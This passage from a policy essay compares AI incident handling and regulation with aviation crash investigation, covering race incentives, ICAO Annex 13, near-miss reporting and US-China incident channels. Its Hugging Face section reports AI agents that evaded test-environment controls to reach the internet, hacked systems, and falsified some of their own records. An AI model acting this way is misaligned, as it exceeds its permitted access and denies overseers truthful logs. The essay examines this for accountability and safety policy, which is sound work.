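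Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is harder to accept. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for a regulator with the power to block models, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Several of the November principles would also hurt Anthropic. A leading developer would reach the waiting period first, and a rival a few months behind could use that time to catch up. Liability for harm caused by carelessness would fall heavily on a rich company with many customers.

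Amodei's support for strict chip export controls does fit the regulatory capture explanation, since the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In a passage Alberto quotes, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Despite its suspicion of an American company's plan, Beijing agreed later that month to talks with Washington on AI.

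Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A company would have a clear commercial reason to prefer pacing to a ban. That does not make pacing the wrong policy, but it is a good reason for legislators to get their advice from people who do not work for AI developers.

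### Whether competition will undo the promises

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a good practice, some job candidates choose it for that reason, and rivals copy the practice to attract staff. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. The evidence is mostly his own account, but OpenAI did promise embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. OpenAI then gave them narrower access, so a rival may copy the visible part of a practice and leave out the more demanding part.

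Both companies also kept releasing frontier models during the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed its next training run. That month METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier, but the company is slowing from a much faster pace.

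A sincere company might ask for rules and keep racing until it gets them, because delaying on its own could lose it the race. Suppose two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100, which goes entirely to the first to build a certain model. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected winnings are 50. If one of them delays for safety, the chance that its model causes a disaster falls by three percentage points, but its chance of winning falls to 20%, which lowers its expected winnings by 30. The delay is worthwhile only if the company counts the disaster as a loss to itself of at least 1,000 (30 ÷ 0.03), ten times the prize. Courts cannot take more from a company than it owns, so liability alone would not justify the delay.

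If a law makes both companies delay, each keeps its 50% chance and loses only what the delay itself takes from it. Both could therefore reasonably support such a law even if neither would slow down much alone. A cynical company would also support the law and keep racing if it expected the law never to pass, so continued racing is poor evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Their lobbying is more informative, especially if they support a specific bill that would hurt their company more than its rivals.

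The calculation assumes that the winner takes everything, which may be wrong. So far, frontier developers have stayed within months of one another and customers have switched between them. If that continues, a developer loses some sales from a short delay, much as an airline does from a grounded aircraft. Amodei himself argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little advantage. But a waiting period is aimed at the case where a model can speed up the building of its successor, and in that case a lead of a few weeks might grow instead of shrinking.

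An airline cannot win the world market by skipping maintenance for six weeks, so aviation's safety incentives have never been tested by a race like the one in AI. Some of these incentives partly apply to AI. A serious accident could discredit the whole industry, and voters' unhappiness about AI was already an issue in the November 2026 elections. But customers have not abandoned AI after the hacking incidents of 2026. Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official, told the Associated Press that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

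The commercial reasons to support oversight are weaker still. A safety certificate opens almost no foreign markets to an AI developer, because governments rarely ask for one. No treaty settles who pays when a model causes harm abroad, so insurers have little basis for estimating liability. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports under international standards, and the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories could use this work to create an audit like IATA's without waiting for a law, if they were willing to publish the standard and expel any member that failed the audit.

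Congress could change American companies' incentives more quickly by applying the same delay to all of them. Trump might veto such a law, and it would not bind Chinese developers. American companies would therefore still have a reason to resist a long delay, unless China adopted a similar one or the United States kept a large enough lead to stay ahead despite the delay.

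## Learning from accidents

Companies in a race have reasons to hurry and to hide their failures. Airlines compete too, but the causes of a crash usually become public because governments agreed decades ago on who investigates, who may take part and what investigators publish.

### How states investigate a crash

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020) to the Chicago Convention requires the state where an aircraft crashes to investigate. That state must also send notice "with a minimum of delay", even if it does not yet have all the details, to the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Each of those states may send a representative, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer, to examine the wreckage and help read the flight recorders.

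The only purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents. Any proceedings to establish blame must be separate, and the investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose mistakes may be among the causes. The investigators decide the scope of the investigation, and the state must give them unrestricted access to the evidence. The annex restricts other uses of cockpit recordings and witness statements, because witnesses might stop talking if they expected their statements to be used in court.

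Investigators send a preliminary report to the other states and ICAO within 30 days. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the investigating state may keep this report confidential. The state must publish the final report, within 12 months if possible. Investigators can recommend safety measures at any stage. A state that receives a recommendation does not have to follow it, but must say within 90 days what it will do or why it will do nothing.

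After the Lion Air crash of October 2018, for example, Indonesia led the investigation, and the United States took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. Indonesia published a preliminary report after 30 days and the final report within a year. The preliminary report showed that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its own nose down. A second 737 MAX crashed more than three months later, so a prompt investigation does not guarantee quick action on its findings.

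States sometimes ignore the rules. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022 with 132 people aboard, and three years later China had still not published a final report. Its aviation authority said that disclosure could endanger national security.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake in the same area and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

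The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA money. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

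Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. In the late 1970s, NASA analysed reports from crews who had missed an altitude or a clearance because paperwork or conversation had distracted them. In 1981 the FAA banned non-essential activities in airline cockpits during take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. The reports were only part of the reason for the ban, since crash investigators had found the same problem.

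### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide. From 1968 to 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, which made flying about 39 times safer. Results for single years vary widely because fatal crashes are now rare. ICAO counted one in 2023, ten in 2024 and four in 2025.

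Nobody can reliably say how much of this improvement came from investigation and how much from better technology, because the two work together. A device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground already existed when the TWA airliner crashed. The crash led the FAA to require it on large airliners within weeks, and such accidents became much rarer among American airlines.

Better technology probably explains most of the safety gains in the early years of jet travel, when jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. It explains less of the later gains. Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–22 the risk was about 36 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest, although airlines in both groups buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Much of that difference must come from training, maintenance and regulation.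 Investigators' recommendations have shaped all three, but no study isolates the effect of those recommendations.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union handled the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in almost the opposite way. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and in 1988 Soviet doctors were still telling American audiences that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. Two local pathologists had quietly kept tissue samples and notes, which later helped show that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Alibek, the defector from Biopreparat, said that workers at the plant had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

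An aviation investigator would have sent a warning about that filter to every similar plant. The Soviet government could not do so, because admitting the accident would have meant admitting that it was breaking the BWC.

Secrecy about an illegal programme caused this, but biologists do not always conceal their accidents. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. The British government published the report of its inquiry, and the case helped persuade other countries to give up their stocks of the virus. Because the laboratory's research was lawful, the government could admit the accident without admitting a breach of the treaty.

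An AI treaty that banned some models would create the same difficulty. A state that lost control of a banned model would have to admit the breach to warn anyone. Negotiators could offer lighter penalties to states that reported such accidents promptly, but a state that expected to escape detection would still have little reason to report one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack began on 11 July and was over by the 13th. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging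 Face to cancel stolen credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

No law gave an independent body the job of investigating. OpenAI investigated itself with help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face published its own account. OpenAI also invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. On 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages and the outside researchers published 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These findings came out about six weeks after the attack, not much slower than an aviation preliminary report.

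The terms of access were much weaker than those in Annex 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, and it could remove any non-public information apart from the broad terms of the arrangement. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

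OpenAI went beyond its original offer by inviting the researchers back twice and giving them more data when they pointed out gaps. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

The choice of dates probably weakened the investigation most. The researchers could examine only events from 26 June onwards, but the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Everything public about those missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. The researchers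 also could not assess OpenAI's planned remedies, whereas a crash investigator can say that a manufacturer's fix is inadequate.

METR also acknowledges a pressure that comes from depending on good relations with AI companies. Its researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions but that they stand by their conclusions. Aviation investigators, by contrast, do not need an invitation from a manufacturer such as Boeing. One reader of the report on the forum LessWrong wanted OpenAI to offer "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States.

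METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigations would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. They could take weeks or months, so METR suggests shorter initial investigations to establish the basic facts, much like aviation's preliminary reports.

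AI investigators have better evidence than aviation investigators in some ways. A flight recorder captures what the crew said, but the transcripts also include much of what the agents wrote while deciding what to do. Researchers can also run the same model again under slightly different conditions. But the agents had looked for ways to alter their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators would therefore need copies of the logs that no model could access.

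### The breach in Australia

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. A government in this position needs to know when the agent got in, when the company noticed, and when the company notified officials. A reporting rule can most directly shorten the delay between discovery and notification, since a company cannot report a breach before noticing it.

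Annex 13 already covers a similar situation. If a state does not know about a serious incident on its territory, such as a near collision between two aircraft overhead, the state that registered or operates the aircraft must notify it, again with a minimum of delay. An equivalent rule for AI would oblige the United States to warn Australia as soon as it knew of an incident. The American government would first need to hear from OpenAI, so the international rule would depend on a domestic one.

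If Australia then investigated, it would have less evidence than Indonesia had after the Lion Air crash. Indonesian divers recovered the wreckage and recorders from their own waters, but most of the evidence about an AI agent is on the developer's servers. Annex 13 requires any state to hand over relevant information that the investigating state requests, and an AI agreement would need a similar rule. The United States could take part as the state of design, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers, but Australia would decide which questions to ask.

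### Reporting laws

Several laws now require developers to report AI incidents:

| Law | When it applies | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
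| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours |

These deadlines are reasonable by aviation's standards, but the laws may not cover the incidents that investigators most need to study. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face attack did neither, but it might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the attack met that test.

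The EU's code sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit the attack better. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says a model it used only internally was the main cause. A lawyer could therefore argue that the attack fell outside the Act.

The laws also make less information public than Annex 13 does. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. None of the three laws creates an independent body like the NTSB to find the causes of incidents and publish recommendations.

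### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the channel in almost the same words but do not define an incident.

The channel's main purpose, unlike that of Annex 13, is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate. A quick message could help, even if neither side ever shared the cause of the accident.

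Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. California and New York require frontier developers to report such incidents, but no federal law does. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

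On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump met Xi two days later and then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of these or of when the two sides would negotiate them. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

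### If the first disaster is the last

The most serious objection to copying aviation is that a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Each plane crash killed at most a few hundred people, and everyone else could learn from it.

Near misses are the best answer to this objection. Annex 13 defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and serious incidents differ from accidents "only in the result". An investigator can learn almost as much from two airliners passing within 50 metres of each other as from a collision.

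Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent has to get past four safeguards to cause a disaster, and that each safeguard fails one time in ten. In 10,000 dangerous situations, about 1,000 agents would get past the first safeguard, 100 past the first two, ten past the first three and one past all four. Engineers could study the cases in which two or three safeguards failed and strengthen the system before a disaster.

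Learning from near misses works only if the next model resembles the last. If a more capable model got past each safeguard half the time, the same 10,000 situations would produce 625 disasters, and developers could not have predicted this from the older model's near misses. Aircraft designs also change, but a new airliner does not look for ways around its safety systems. Near misses are therefore most useful when developers make small changes between models and take time to study each one, which is also an argument for waiting periods.

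In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the researchers who investigated the attack calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. But OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warnings of its own. Reports of near misses help only if somebody has the authority to stop work in response.

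### What would make companies report

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gains some protection and loses little. An AI company that reports one may attract lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators' attention. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company about 10 million dollars or euros. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a company that cared only about money would hide the incident even if it was certain to be caught. An EU fine for a large developer can exceed €1 billion. A fine that large makes reporting cheaper even if the chance of discovery is only 1%. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers would raise that chance.

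Governments could also reduce the legal risks of reporting. American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though they can use the underlying facts. Legislators could give the conclusions of AI accident investigations the same protection and waive fines for companies that promptly report a near miss that harmed nobody. The waiver would have to exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA's does, or companies could use it to excuse recklessness.

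Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and their rivals could probably guess which one a report described. A confidential system could still hide individual employees' identities from the public, though perhaps not from their own managers.

The American nuclear power industry also has few companies, and it offers a better model for how they can share reports. Nine months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they believed another accident anywhere could ruin them all. Its members tell one another about equipment failures and near misses and inspect one another's plants. The institute keeps each plant's rating confidential, but the industry's insurer takes the ratings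 into account when setting premiums. Frontier developers could set up a similar institute without waiting for a treaty, but the nuclear operators had two advantages. Most of them did not compete for the same customers, and a federal regulator could shut down any plant whose operator ignored its problems.
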